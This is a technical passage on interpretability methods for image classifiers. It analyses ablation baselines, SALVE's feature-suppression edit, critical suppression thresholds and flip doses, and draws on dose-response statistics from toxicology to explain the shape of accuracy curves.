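| Statement | Its activation | Partner's activation | λ under zero ablation | λ under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, true | 4 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Pair 1, false | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
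| Pair 2, true | 3.5 | 3.1 | −16.5 | −1.5 |
| Pair 2, false | 3.1 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 1.5 |

In pair 1, setting the neuron to zero overshoots a full reversal for the true statement and exaggerates the original signal for the false one. Mean ablation works as intended on this pair but not on pair 2, because the formula divides by the contrast, which is small there. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. When they resampled from a balanced set of true and false statements, the dose was about equally likely to be near 1, which changes little, or near −1, which is a full swap.

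Unlike α, the axis has a clear zero and unit, but it requires matched pairs of inputs. Statements are easy to pair by swapping one fact, but to pair a photograph of a church with one that differs only in the steeple, an experimenter would have to edit the image.

### Optimal ablation

An earlier proposal chooses the baseline by its effect on the network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which replacing a component's value can do damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts it into a state that it never met in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so they look for the replacement that does the least additional harm:

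a* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the original network's output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is the loss between the two, and E averages over the inputs. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

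Li and Janson compared four ablation methods on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model must supply the recipient's name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. Since all four methods remove the same information about the input, the extra loss under the other three must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation also agreed best with a test that swapped in activations from the same sentence with different names. Its rank correlation with that test was 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

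a* has no closed formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same procedure with up to 1,000 steps. In a sweep, a* could serve as the baseline r. Li and Janson also use partial ablations that mix the original value with the constant, but they use them to search for circuits, not to draw curves.

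The inputs for a suppression curve must include all classes, because on churches alone the best constant would favour "church" and hide the reliance under study. Li and Janson also acknowledge that a fitted constant may bring out mechanisms that the network had not been using for the task. Their method measures how well the network could do without the component, which is closer to necessity than to contribution. The network may still recognise a class after optimal ablation even if most of that class's score comes through the feature in normal operation.

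### Choosing the grid

The operator largely determines the range of doses. For subtraction, the range is 0 to 1. Doses above 1 test the feature's opposite and belong in a separate part of the plot. For steering, the largest |u_l| among the class's images is a natural upper limit. On the signed axis, Ahmad and colleagues tested doses from 1 down to −7 but vouch for their straight-line fits only between 1 and −1, the range that natural activations span. For SALVE, an experimenter can mark α = 1/max|c_j|, where the first weights reach zero, and keep increasing α until the class's accuracy levels off. The same plot should include the accuracy of the other classes to show when the edit stops being specific.

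The spacing of doses matters most where accuracy drops. Suppose accuracy is 95% at s = 0.4 and 10% at s = 0.6. Linear interpolation puts α50 at about 0.51, but a steep drop could lie anywhere between the two doses. Adding a dose every 0.02 between them locates the drop to within 0.02. For single images, Flovik similarly finds the two values of α between which the logit changes sign and interpolates between them. The coarse points beyond the drop should stay in the grid. In some of Flovik's retrained networks, accuracy partly recovered at higher α, which would not have shown up in a search that stopped at the first drop.

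A fine grid of doses takes little compute when the edit affects only the last layer. The experimenter can store each image's activation vector once and recompute the logits at each dose with a single matrix multiplication. Edits at earlier layers require rerunning the layers after them at each dose. In Li's experiments, this added about 1.08 seconds per pair of features for an edit at layer 6 of 12 in one encoder, and 0.14 seconds for an edit at layer 11 in another.

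Every sweep also needs two reference points. The unedited point is the original network, run without any editing code. A zero-dose run should reproduce its outputs exactly if the operator preserves the reconstruction error, and Li confirmed that passing unedited activations through the later layers gave identical outputs. SALVE passes this check by construction, since α = 0 leaves every weight unchanged.

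The reconstruction-only point comes from a run like Sharma's, which uses the rebuilt activations and suppresses nothing. If an operator discards the reconstruction error, its curve starts at this point. Suppose the network classifies 98% of churches correctly with its original activations and 91% with the rebuilt ones. The autoencoder then causes the first 7 points of any loss, and the dose causes only the drop below 91%. The point is worth recording even for operators that keep the error, because a low value means that some of the evidence for the class lies outside all the latents, where no dose applied to a latent can affect it.

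## The strength at which a class's evidence reaches zero

No value of SALVE's α removes only the tested feature, so the scale needs another reference point. Flovik uses the critical suppression threshold, α_crit. This is the value of α at which an image's true-class logit, excluding its bias, first reaches zero. Each image has its own threshold, and the median over a class's images summarises the class.

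### Deriving the estimate

Entry j of the activation vector contributes t_j = w_ij x_j to the logit of class i. Leaving out the bias, which is the same for every image, the logit is

z_i = Σ_j t_j

The edit scales each contribution by the same factor as its weight:

z′_i(α) = Σ_j t_j · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

As long as α is below 1/|c_j| for every entry, the maximum has no effect, and the expression becomes a straight line:

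z′_i(α) = Σ_j t_j − α Σ_j |c_j| t_j = z_i − αR_i, where R_i = Σ_j |c_j| w_ij x_j

R_i is the rate at which the logit falls at the start of the sweep. Setting the line to zero gives the estimate:

α_crit ≈ z_i / R_i

Take an image from a new hypothetical class A, with three activation entries.

| Entry | Contribution | Absolute value of c | Product | α at which the entry's weight reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
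| 1 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.40 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 10 |
| Total | z = 3.5 | | R = 2.65 | |

The linear estimate is 3.5/2.65, or 1.32.

Dividing R_i by z_i shows what this number measures:

R_i / z_i = Σ_j (t_j / z_i)|c_j|

The fractions t_j/z_i are the entries' shares of the logit and sum to one, so the ratio is an average of |c_j| weighted by those shares. The estimate is the inverse of that average. Class A's shares are 86%, 29% and −14%, and the average is 0.757. The threshold is low when most of the logit comes from entries where the decoder direction is large.

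α_crit does not reflect the size of the score, because if every activation were ten times larger, z_i and R_i would both grow tenfold and α_crit would stay the same. This matters for Flovik's proposal, left to future work, to look for images vulnerable to adversarial perturbations (small input changes designed to cause a mistake) among those with a low α_crit. A perturbation that shifts the activations by a fixed amount should have less effect on the larger activations than on the original ones, even though α_crit is the same for both.

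The threshold also applies to the whole logit. Flovik describes α_crit as the strength that brings the feature's contribution to zero, but z_i includes everything that reaches the class through the activation vector. Image B in the earlier comparison of operators contained none of the tested feature. Of its 10 church points, 6 came through an entry with |c| = 0.8 and 4 through an entry with c = 0. R is then 4.8, and the formula gives a threshold of 2.08 for a feature that the image lacks. The exact logit never reaches zero, because the edit cannot change the 4 points from the entry with c = 0.

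The corresponding dose for subtraction avoids this problem. The logit reaches zero at s = z_i/(u_l w_i · D_l), the inverse of the feature's share of the logit, and no such dose exists for an image without the feature. This ratio measures the feature's contribution to the logit, whereas α_crit measures how far the class's evidence overlaps with the entries that the feature uses.

### The exact root

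Class A's estimate of 1.32 lies beyond α = 1.25, where the first entry's weight reaches zero. The real weight stays at zero, but the straight line continues as if the weight became negative. At α = 1.25 the logit is still 0.1875. Only entries 2 and 3 remain beyond that point, so the logit falls by 0.25 per unit of α instead of 2.65. α must therefore increase by another 0.75 for the logit to reach zero, so the exact root is 2.0, about one and a half times the estimate.

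At that dose, entry 2 still contributes 0.4 and entry 3 contributes −0.4, so the remaining evidence for the class and against it cancels out. Flovik calls this threshold "total evidence loss", but in this example some evidence remains.

Flovik finds the root numerically by interpolating across the grid interval in which z′_i changes sign. The function consists of straight segments that meet at the values 1/|c_j|, so the interpolation is exact if no such value falls inside the interval.

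It is also possible to do without the grid. On each segment, the line through the surviving entries has its root at

α = Σ t_j / Σ |c_j| t_j, summed over the entries whose weights are still above zero

α_crit is the root of the first segment that contains its own root. For class A, the segment from 0 to 1.25 has its root at 1.32, outside the segment. The segment from 1.25 to 3.33 has its root at 0.5/0.25 = 2.0, inside the segment, so α_crit is 2.0. ResNet-18 has 512 entries, so it needs at most 512 of these divisions per image. Unlike a grid search, this method cannot miss a brief dip below zero.

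Flovik also mentions a threshold for enhancement when the logit starts out negative. Enhancement multiplies weights by 1 + α|c_j|, which never reaches zero, so the linear formula for the threshold, −z_i/R_i, is exact for positive R_i.

### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

Flovik presents z_i/R_i as a lower bound on the exact threshold. That is true under a condition. Once the edit has cut an entry's weight to zero, the entry's true factor is 0, while the line uses the negative number 1 − α|c_j|. The exact logit therefore differs from the line by

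z′_i(α) − (z_i − αR_i) = Σ t_j (α|c_j| − 1), summed over the cut entries

If this sum is never negative before α = z_i/R_i, the logit stays on or above the line and cannot reach zero earlier, so the bound holds. This happens when the cut entries' contributions, each weighted by how far α has passed that entry's cut-off, are positive on balance. If the sum is negative at z_i/R_i, the logit has already crossed zero and the estimate is too high.

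If class A keeps its values of |c| but its contributions change to −0.5, 4.0 and −1.0, then z = 2.5 and R = 0.7, so the estimate is 3.57, but the exact root is 2.73. The first entry counts against the class, so weakening it raises the class's evidence until the entry's weight reaches zero at α = 1.25. The estimate is too high because the line keeps adding this increase after that point, although there is nothing left to remove.

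Such failures are probably uncommon for a dominant feature, because the entries where it is large should mostly support its class. They can still occur when a feature supports its class by lowering an entry with a negative weight, because the rest of that entry counts against the class.

Flovik supports the bound with boxplots of the two thresholds, side by side for each class. Boxplots compare distributions, so they cannot show that the estimate lies below the exact root on every image. The two boxes may not represent the same images, since the two methods have different exclusion rules. A scatter plot of one threshold against the other would be a better test.

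### How often the approximation holds

To check the approximation, Flovik took each image's numerical α_crit and computed 1 − α_crit|c_j| for every entry. A negative value means the edit cut that entry before the logit reached zero. The values were concentrated above zero for ResNet-18, but a large share fell below zero for the vision transformer. Flovik concludes that the approximation holds for most ResNet-18 samples and fails for most transformer samples.

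However, the check pools all entries of all images, and the line is guaranteed to be exact for an image only if none of its entries has been cut. A few cut entries out of 512 would barely show in the pooled distribution, even though they have the largest |c_j|. Two of class A's three values are positive (0.4 and 0.8, against −0.6), but its estimate is still a third too low.

The strict condition is hard to meet. For the logit to reach zero before the first cut, the weighted average of |c_j| would have to exceed the largest |c_j|, which is impossible if all the weights are positive. So the image needs substantial negative contributions through entries that the feature hardly uses. The ResNet-18 result is therefore good evidence that the edit cuts few entries, but weaker evidence that the formula is accurate for most images. The ratio of the two thresholds on each image would measure the error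 directly.

Flovik found that the estimate was a much more conservative bound for the transformer. One explanation is that much of the transformer's class score comes through entries with small |c_j|, so α has to go far beyond the first cuts. This fits Flovik's suggestion that other features entangled with the dominant one keep supporting the class. Flovik also suggests that the network's curved, nonlinear representation space may be responsible, but this explanation is less direct. The edit comes after all the nonlinear layers, so curvature could matter only by shaping the activations and the decoder directions. For a given activation vector, z′_i(α) is piecewise linear in both networks and bends only where an entry reaches zero.

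### Which images drop out

Both methods use only images with z_i > 0, on the grounds that these are initially classified in favour of their class. However, another class may have a higher logit, and an image with a negative z_i may still be classified correctly if the other classes' logits are even lower. The analytical method also requires R_i > 0, which avoids dividing by zero and rules out negative thresholds. The numerical method requires the logit to cross from positive to negative.

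With class A's values of |c|, the two methods can exclude different images.

| Contributions | z | R | Linear estimate | Exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 1.0, −0.5 (class A) | 3.5 | 2.65 | 1.32 | Crosses zero at 2.0 |
| 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 1.64 | Reaches zero at 10 without crossing, excluded |
| −2.0, 4.0, −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | Excluded | Crosses zero at 2.73 |

In the second row, all three entries support the class, so the logit shrinks towards zero but cannot become negative. It reaches zero only when the last entry does. By the definition, α_crit is 10, five times the value for class A, but the numerical procedure finds no change of sign and drops the image. In the third row, the edit at first removes more negative evidence than positive, so the logit rises.

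The numerical method also excludes any image whose crossing lies beyond the end of the grid. Either way, the images hardest to suppress are excluded, so the class's median is too low. Flovik does not report how many images the rules exclude, so the size of this bias is unknown.

Medical statisticians call this problem right-censoring, which occurs when a study ends or a patient leaves before the event of interest. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 event times under a design that censors about 31% of cases. The true median was 25. Discarding the censored cases gave an estimate of 22.06, while the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case for as long as it remains under observation, gave 25.09. Discarding them caused a larger error in the upper quartile, giving 30.42 when the true value was 35.37.

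The remedy is simpler in a sweep because every image goes through the same doses. The experimenter can treat images with no crossing as having thresholds above the largest dose tested, then take the median of the whole set. Suppose five images have thresholds of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0, and four have no crossing. The median of the five is 1.4, but the median of all nine is 2.0. If more than half the images have no crossing, the median is "above the largest α tested".

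Other summaries can shift in the opposite direction. *How to account for the uncertainty from standard toxicity tests* (Charles, Wu and Ducrot, 2021) studies herbicide trials in which some plant species needed more than the highest tested rate to show a 50% effect. Discarding those species can remove the most tolerant ones. When Charles and colleagues kept them as censored values and included the uncertainty of the other estimates, the estimated rate that would affect the most sensitive 5% of species often fell. One likely reason is that tolerant species widen the fitted distribution at both ends. Fitting a distribution to α_crit to find a class's most fragile images would raise the same problem.

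### Why zero is an arbitrary target

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a class whose logit is zero may or may not be the most probable one. With logits of 0, −4 and −4, the first class has a probability of 0.96. With logits of 5, 9 and 2, its probability is 0.02, although its logit is well above zero.

Subtracting the same vector from the last-layer weights of every output shifts all the logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The part of the weights that all outputs share therefore cannot be identified from the predictions. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this subtraction to compress language models in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*.

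α_crit does depend on it. Suppose the subtraction lowers the second contribution by 0.3 for every class. Class A's contributions become 3.0, 0.7 and −0.5, and its exact threshold drops from 2.0 to 1.25. The probabilities stay the same at every dose of the sweep, because SALVE scales a given entry by the same factor for all classes. Two classifiers can thus have identical accuracy and probability curves but different values of α_crit. Training on the usual cross-entropy loss doesn't settle the matter, since the loss is the same for both. The shared part depends on the random initial weights and the optimiser as well as on the data. It may have been small in Flovik's networks, whose last layers were new, but the method does not ensure this.

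In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude from the same property of softmax that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". For tests that delete pixels and record the change in output, they recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in the logit. They also show that a logit can be read as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical the input is of the class. On that reading, suppression might make an image a less typical church without making it more like anything else. A logit of zero would still be arbitrary, because the normalising constant is unknown.

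When there is only one logit, a score of zero does have a meaning: with the bias included, it is a probability of exactly one half. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes a way of steering a model with a binary logistic probe, a small classifier that turns one score g into a probability. The goal is to find the smallest push that reaches a chosen probability p*. If each unit of push raises the score by w · v, the required strength is (logit(p*) − g)/(w · v), where logit(p*) is the score that corresponds to p*. This has the same form as z_i/R_i, but here the target score corresponds to a specific probability.

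Logits are still worth using because they are sums over entries, which the derivation of α_crit requires, and because they keep changing after probabilities have levelled off near 0 or 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) suggests computing contributions to the logits for the second reason, and subtracting the mean contribution over all classes to correct for softmax.

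The same correction would work for α_crit. For each entry j, we would subtract the average weight over all classes from w_ij before computing the threshold. This removes the part shared by all classes, so the evidence reaches zero when the true class's logit, ignoring biases, has fallen to the average over all classes. At that point, at least one other class must have an equal or higher logit, again ignoring biases. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies a related correction when measuring an ablation's effect. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's original probabilities, so that an equal fall in every logit counts as no effect.

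Flovik acknowledges that the derivation treats the logits as independent, and defends α_crit as a "practical and interpretable proxy" for a class's sensitivity. The ResNet-18 results give this some support, since the numerical thresholds were close to α50, the dose at which a class's accuracy falls to 50%. In that network, a class's logit was apparently near zero when other classes' logits overtook it. The gap between the thresholds and α50 was larger in the transformer, so the proxy needs checking against actual predictions in each new network.

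## The strength at which predictions change

An image's flip dose is the dose at which another class's logit equals the true class's logit. Unlike α_crit, it depends on the competing classes as well as the true one. An experimenter can calculate it for any of the edits described so far.

### Flip doses when a latent is removed

Take subtraction just before a linear last layer. Removing a fraction s of latent l lowers the logit of the true class y by s·u_l(w_y · D_l) and that of a competitor c by s·u_l(w_c · D_l). The gap between them closes at the difference between these two rates, so the competitor draws level at

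s_c = (z_y − z_c) / [u_l (w_y − w_c) · D_l]

where the logits include their biases. The formula applies only if the denominator is positive. If the edit costs the competitor as much as the true class, or more, the gap never closes. The flip dose s* is the smallest s_c among the competitors that can catch up.

The class that started in second place may not be the first to catch up with the top class. Suppose a latent for towers contributes to the logits of a church photograph as follows:

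| Class | Logit | Part that comes through the latent | Gap to church | Rate at which the gap closes | s_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 10 | 6 | | | |
| Castle | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Garage | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |

Castle, the runner-up, is only two points behind church, but the edit lowers its score almost as much as church's. Garage loses nothing, so it overtakes church at s = 0.83. An experimenter who checked only castle would get a dose of 2 and wrongly conclude that removing the latent doesn't change the prediction.

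A flip dose above 1 means that full removal does not change the prediction, so recording "no flip by s = 1" for such an image is better than quoting the number. Every image in Sharma's test of eight aircraft latents belongs in this group. Zeroing a latent across the whole image lowered the margin by 0.113 on average, and by 0.352 for the most influential one, which responds to the wings and engine areas of the Boeing 747. Blurring the surrounding region lowered the margin by 4.9 on average and usually left the prediction unchanged, so most of these images probably had margins many times larger than any single latent's contribution.

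### Two classes under SALVE's edit

Class A from the previous section lost all its evidence at α = 2.0. A second class, B, receives contributions of 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4 through the same three entries. We assume that the two classes have equal biases.

| Entry | Absolute value of c | Class A | Class B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
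| Logit | | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| R, the initial rate of fall | | 2.65 | 0.72 | 1.93 |

For α up to 1.25, where the first weight reaches zero, A's logit is 3.5 − 2.65α and B's is 2.0 − 0.72α. The two are equal at α = 1.5/1.93 ≈ 0.78, where both are 1.44. The prediction therefore changes from A to B while A's logit is still about 41% of its original value.

This calculation weakens the weights of both classes, as SALVE does. If the edit applied only to A's row of weights, B would stay at 2.0 and A would fall to that level at α = 1.5/2.65, or 0.57. This dose is smaller because the edit no longer lowers B's score too. The prediction therefore changes at 0.57 when the edit weakens only A's use of these entries, and at 0.78 when it weakens the whole classifier's use of them.

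The exact method for α_crit also works here. Let d_j be the difference between the two classes' contributions through entry j. On each straight segment, the gap reaches zero at

α = (b_y − b_c + Σ d_j) / Σ |c_j| d_j, summed over the entries whose weights are still above zero

The first segment that contains its own root gives the dose for that competitor, and the flip dose is the smallest of these doses across all competitors. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per image.

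Unlike α_crit, the flip dose does not depend on the part of the weights that all classes share. Lowering the second contribution by 0.3 for every class, which changed A's α_crit, leaves the last column of the table unchanged, so B still overtakes A at 0.78. For the single-row edit, however, the same subtraction moves the flip dose from 0.57 to 0.59.

### How flip doses make up the accuracy curve

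Suppose that no image changes its prediction more than once during the sweep. An image is then correct at dose α exactly when its flip dose α* is above α, and the class's accuracy is

accuracy(α) = (1/N) Σ 1[α*⁽ⁿ⁾ > α], summed over the class's N images

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. Images the network misclassifies from the start are given a flip dose of zero. The accuracy curve is thus the share of images that have not yet flipped.

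*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for attacks on a classifier's input. Its curve gives the share of inputs for which the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake is larger than ε. The curve never rises as ε grows, because an attacker allowed a perturbation of size ε may also use a smaller one. A suppression sweep applies exactly α, so an image's prediction can flip at one strength and return at a higher one. With SALVE's edit, a large enough α leaves only the biases, so accuracy on the class with the largest bias must end at 100%, however low it fell at smaller α. When predictions return, the share of images that have never flipped is lower than the accuracy, and plotting both shows how far the identity holds.

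The identity is much older than neural networks. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, defines an individual lethal dose as the smallest dose that kills a particular organism. The percentage killed by a given dose is therefore the share of the population whose lethal dose is no higher than that. Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, calls the individual value a tolerance and describes the response curve as the cumulative distribution of tolerances. In one of Finney's examples, batches of about 50 aphids were sprayed with the insecticide rotenone. The share affected rose from 12% at 2.6 milligrams per litre to 52% at 5.1 and 88% at 10.2. About half the aphids therefore had tolerances below 5.1, but the percentage doesn't measure how ill any one of them was.

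*Why the Same Dose of Botulinum Toxin A Is Less Predictable* interprets the curve for a group of patients as showing how critical doses differ between them, not the probability that a given patient responds. The distinction applies even more clearly to images, because a fixed network gives the same answer each time it sees the same image at the same dose. All the width of an accuracy curve therefore comes from differences between images.

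Every run of a sweep starts from the unedited network, so the experimenter can give every image every dose and record each flip dose without assuming anything about the distribution. Toxicologists can rarely measure tolerance this directly. Finney describes one way to do it, by giving an anaesthetised cat a slow infusion of the heart drug digitalis until it dies, but finds it hard to imagine an equivalent for insects. Giving one animal a series of rising doses works only if the earlier doses leave no lasting effect. Toxicologists therefore usually give each dose to a separate batch and infer the distribution, often by assuming that the logarithms of the tolerances follow a normal curve.

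### Why a steep drop does not reveal a switch

By the identity, a curve stays flat and then falls sharply when the images have similar flip doses. This is a simpler explanation than a switch inside the network. Finney makes the same point about poisons. Two poisons may have the same median lethal dose, but the one with the narrower spread of tolerances has the steeper curve. Two hypothetical classes of five images each show the effect.

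| | Flip doses | Accuracy at 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 | At 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread | 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.82, 0.86 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Wide spread | 0.20, 0.50, 0.78, 1.10, 1.50 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The margins of all ten images could be falling linearly with dose. Accuracy drops abruptly in the first class because each prediction is either right or wrong, and five margins happen to reach zero at almost the same dose.

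Flovik describes the vision transformer's features as "modular switches". The accuracy figures support this in the sense that one can turn off a class without much harm to the others. If the term instead means that the network has an internal threshold below which it stops using the feature, an accuracy curve cannot show this. SALVE's edit could not produce such a threshold anyway, because every logit changes continuously with α. A threshold is possible in a network edited at an earlier layer, and the way to look for it is to plot a single image's margin against the dose.

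SALVE's edit may itself bring the flip doses closer together. If biases are ignored, doubling all of an image's activations changes neither α_crit nor the flip dose under SALVE, so images that differ only in how strongly they activate the network flip at the same dose. Under steering, doubling the activations doubles the flip dose. With a single competing class, a steering curve is the distribution of the original margins on a rescaled axis.

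### When α50 is the median flip dose

*Methods of estimating the LD 50 in quantal response data* defines the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals, as the median of the tolerance distribution. The dose α50 is its counterpart for a class that starts at 100% accuracy, because the predictions for half the images have changed when accuracy has fallen to 50%.

Few classes start at exactly 100%. Let a₀ be the starting accuracy and F(α) the share of initially correct images that have flipped by dose α. If the images that start out wrong stay wrong, then

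accuracy(α) = a₀(1 − F(α))

and accuracy reaches 50% when F = 1 − 0.5/a₀.

| Starting accuracy | Initially correct images that have flipped at α50 | Accuracy when half of them have flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 47% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 60% | 17% | 30% |

For any class that starts below 100% accuracy, α50 is therefore reached before half the initially correct images have flipped. If the correct images in two classes have the same flip doses but one class starts at lower accuracy, that class will have a lower α50 and seem to rely more on its feature. A class that starts below 50% has no usable α50.

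Toxicologists have the same problem when some insects would have died without any poison. Finney corrects for this with Abbott's formula, P = (P′ − C)/(1 − C), where P′ is the total share dead, C is the share that would have died anyway, and P is the share of the remaining insects that the poison killed. In one trial of an insecticidal root on grain beetles, a weak spray affected 46% of the insects. Finney takes C as 17%, which gives a rate of 35% for the poison alone. If a class starts at 80% accuracy, C is 20%, and an error rate of 50% gives P = 37.5%, as in the table.

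Toxicologists need the formula because they can't tell which of the dead insects would have died anyway. In a sweep, the unedited run shows which images the classifier already gets wrong, so the experimenter can leave them out and report the median flip dose of the rest, along with the starting accuracy.

### SALVE's curves on the convolutional network

Flovik first demonstrates the edit on a photograph from outside Imagenette that shows both a church and a golf ball. ResNet-18 predicts church. Suppressing the dominant church latent changes the prediction to golf ball, and so does enhancing the golf ball latent. The prediction changes once the margin between the two logits closes, and either lowering the church logit or raising the golf ball logit can close it.

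On the Imagenette test set, accuracy on churches stays stable as α rises, then drops sharply and ends near zero, while accuracy on the other classes remains high. The other nine classes follow the same pattern when Flovik suppresses their own dominant latents, but their accuracy drops at different values of α. Flovik interprets these differences as differences in reliance, but they could also reflect differences in margin.

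Flovik compares each class's α50 with the distribution of α_crit across that class's images. For ResNet-18, the numerical α_crit aligns well with α50, but Flovik shows this only in a plot, without a table of values or a measure of the agreement. Computing α_crit and the dose at which the prediction flips for each image would show whether the images that lose their evidence first also flip first. This matters if α_crit is used to identify fragile images.

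On CIFAR-100, Flovik reports a sweep for one class, aquarium fish, in a network with an overall accuracy of about 80%. Suppressing latent 19 lowers the class's accuracy in much the same way as on Imagenette. Flovik does not give the class's own starting accuracy, so we cannot tell how far its α50 would be from the median flip dose.

### What steering and ROME add

Flovik compares SALVE with two other ways of suppressing a class, one of which is steering. Like SALVE, steering brings accuracy on churches near zero with little effect on the other classes, and the two methods produce similar curves on all ten Imagenette classes. For aquarium fish on CIFAR-100, Flovik describes the patterns under SALVE and steering as nearly identical, and concludes that the quality of the latents limits the result more than the choice of edit does. One class is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it is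 consistent with the overlap between latents that Flovik observed on the same dataset.

The other comparison is with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing facts stored in language models. Flovik adapts it to the last layer of ResNet-18. The procedure takes the activation vector k of one representative church image and a list v* of desired logits, which is the image's original list with the church logit replaced by −10. The new weights are

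W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Apart from biases, the edited network gives image k the logits in v*. The logits of any other image x change by a fraction k·x/‖k‖² of the change for k. For example, if the church logit of k falls from 12 to −10, the church logit of an image with a fraction of 0.6 falls by 13.2. Flovik finds that accuracy on churches again drops to near zero, while accuracy on the other classes is largely unaffected.

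ROME suppresses the class about as well as SALVE without using a latent or an autoencoder, which weakens the case for reading SALVE's outcome as a measure of reliance. The last layer evidently offers several ways to lower one class's score, so near-zero accuracy on one class and high accuracy on the rest do not show that the class depends on its dominant feature.

However, the low damage to other classes is more informative for SALVE than for ROME. ROME changes almost only the church row of the weights, and lowering the church logit cannot cause a photograph of a golf ball to be mistaken for something else. SALVE weakens the same entries for all ten classes, so the low damage to the other nine is evidence that the entries used by the church latent matter more for recognising churches than for recognising anything else.

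### The gap in the vision transformer

The vision transformer's curves have the same general shape, but their thresholds vary more between classes. Flovik's appendix is inconsistent about where the curves end. It first reports that all classes could be suppressed to near-zero accuracy, but later offers an explanation for curves in the same plot that level off above zero even at high α. Both can be true only if the plateaus are very low, and Flovik gives no figures for them. A plateau below 50% does not affect α50, because the median does not depend on how high a dose the most resistant images need. But some images then have no flip dose within the range tested, so the class has no meaningful mean flip dose.

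Flovik also finds that α50 and the numerical α_crit are further apart in the transformer than in ResNet-18. Flovik hypothesizes that this is because transformers learn a curved representation space and because their logits are less confident and more evenly distributed, so a smaller change is enough for a competing class to overtake the predicted one. Flovik does not test this hypothesis.

The part about confidence is plausible, and the example of classes A and B shows why. While no weight has reached zero, the ratio of the two doses for an image is

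flip dose / α_crit = (margin / z_y) / (1 − R_c/R_y)

For class A, the ratio is 0.43/0.73, or 0.59. If the margin were a smaller share of the logit, the ratio would be smaller too. An experimenter could check this without suppressing anything, by comparing margins and logits in the two unedited networks.

The evidence on curvature is less directly relevant, because a SALVE sweep moves neither the input nor the activations. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022), which Flovik cites, moved input images in a straight line towards an adversarial example and found that the output followed a curved path around some data. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) found that the output representation of a standard ViT-B/16 is more curved than the pixel input. Curvature could contribute to the gap only indirectly, perhaps through smaller margins,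 since the 2022 paper also links it to underconfident predictions. One possible test is to apply the same fine-tuning to a ViT-B/16 trained with the self-supervised method DINO, which has a straighter representation than the standard version. If curvature causes the gap, the gap should be smaller in that network.

Two other causes do not require curvature. The first is cutting weights to zero, which Flovik found to be common in the transformer. In the example, this raises the strength at which class A loses its evidence from the linear estimate of 1.32 to 2.0 but leaves the flip at 0.78, so the ratio falls from 0.59 to 0.39. The second is the part of the weights that all classes share, which affects α_crit but not α50. Subtracting the average weights over all classes before computing α_crit would show how much of the transformer's gap comes from this shared part.

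## Where the lost confidence goes

Softmax probabilities sum to one, so if suppression lowers one class's probability by 0.4, the probabilities of the other classes must rise by 0.4 in total. This shift is called confidence reallocation. The flip dose is the dose at which another class becomes the most probable. Reallocation shows which class that is and how the rest of the probability is spread.

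### When the other classes keep their proportions

The ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, biases included:

p_i / p_k = exp(z_i − z_k)

If an edit lowers only the logit of the true class y, the differences among the other classes stay the same, and so do their proportions. Each of them grows by the same factor:

p_k(α) = p_k(0) · (1 − p_y(α)) / (1 − p_y(0))

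Suppose the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for church, 0.3 for castle and 0.1 for garage, and the edit changes these to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The increases for castle and garage give no information about the feature, because anyone could calculate them from the original probabilities and the new one for church. Flovik's adaptation of ROME comes close to this case because it changes little besides the church row of the last layer.

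SALVE changes every row. Until a weight reaches zero, the logit of class k falls by αR_k, where R_k is its initial rate of fall. The ratio between two competing classes then changes with the dose:

p_i(α) / p_k(α) = [p_i(0) / p_k(0)] · exp(α(R_k − R_i))

Class i gains on class k if less of its score than of class k's comes through the entries that the edit weakens most. The same formula holds for subtraction just before the last layer, with s·u_l(w_k · D_l) in place of αR_k. In both cases the logarithm of the ratio changes linearly with the dose, and a slope of zero means that the edit affects the two classes equally.

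### A third class in the worked example

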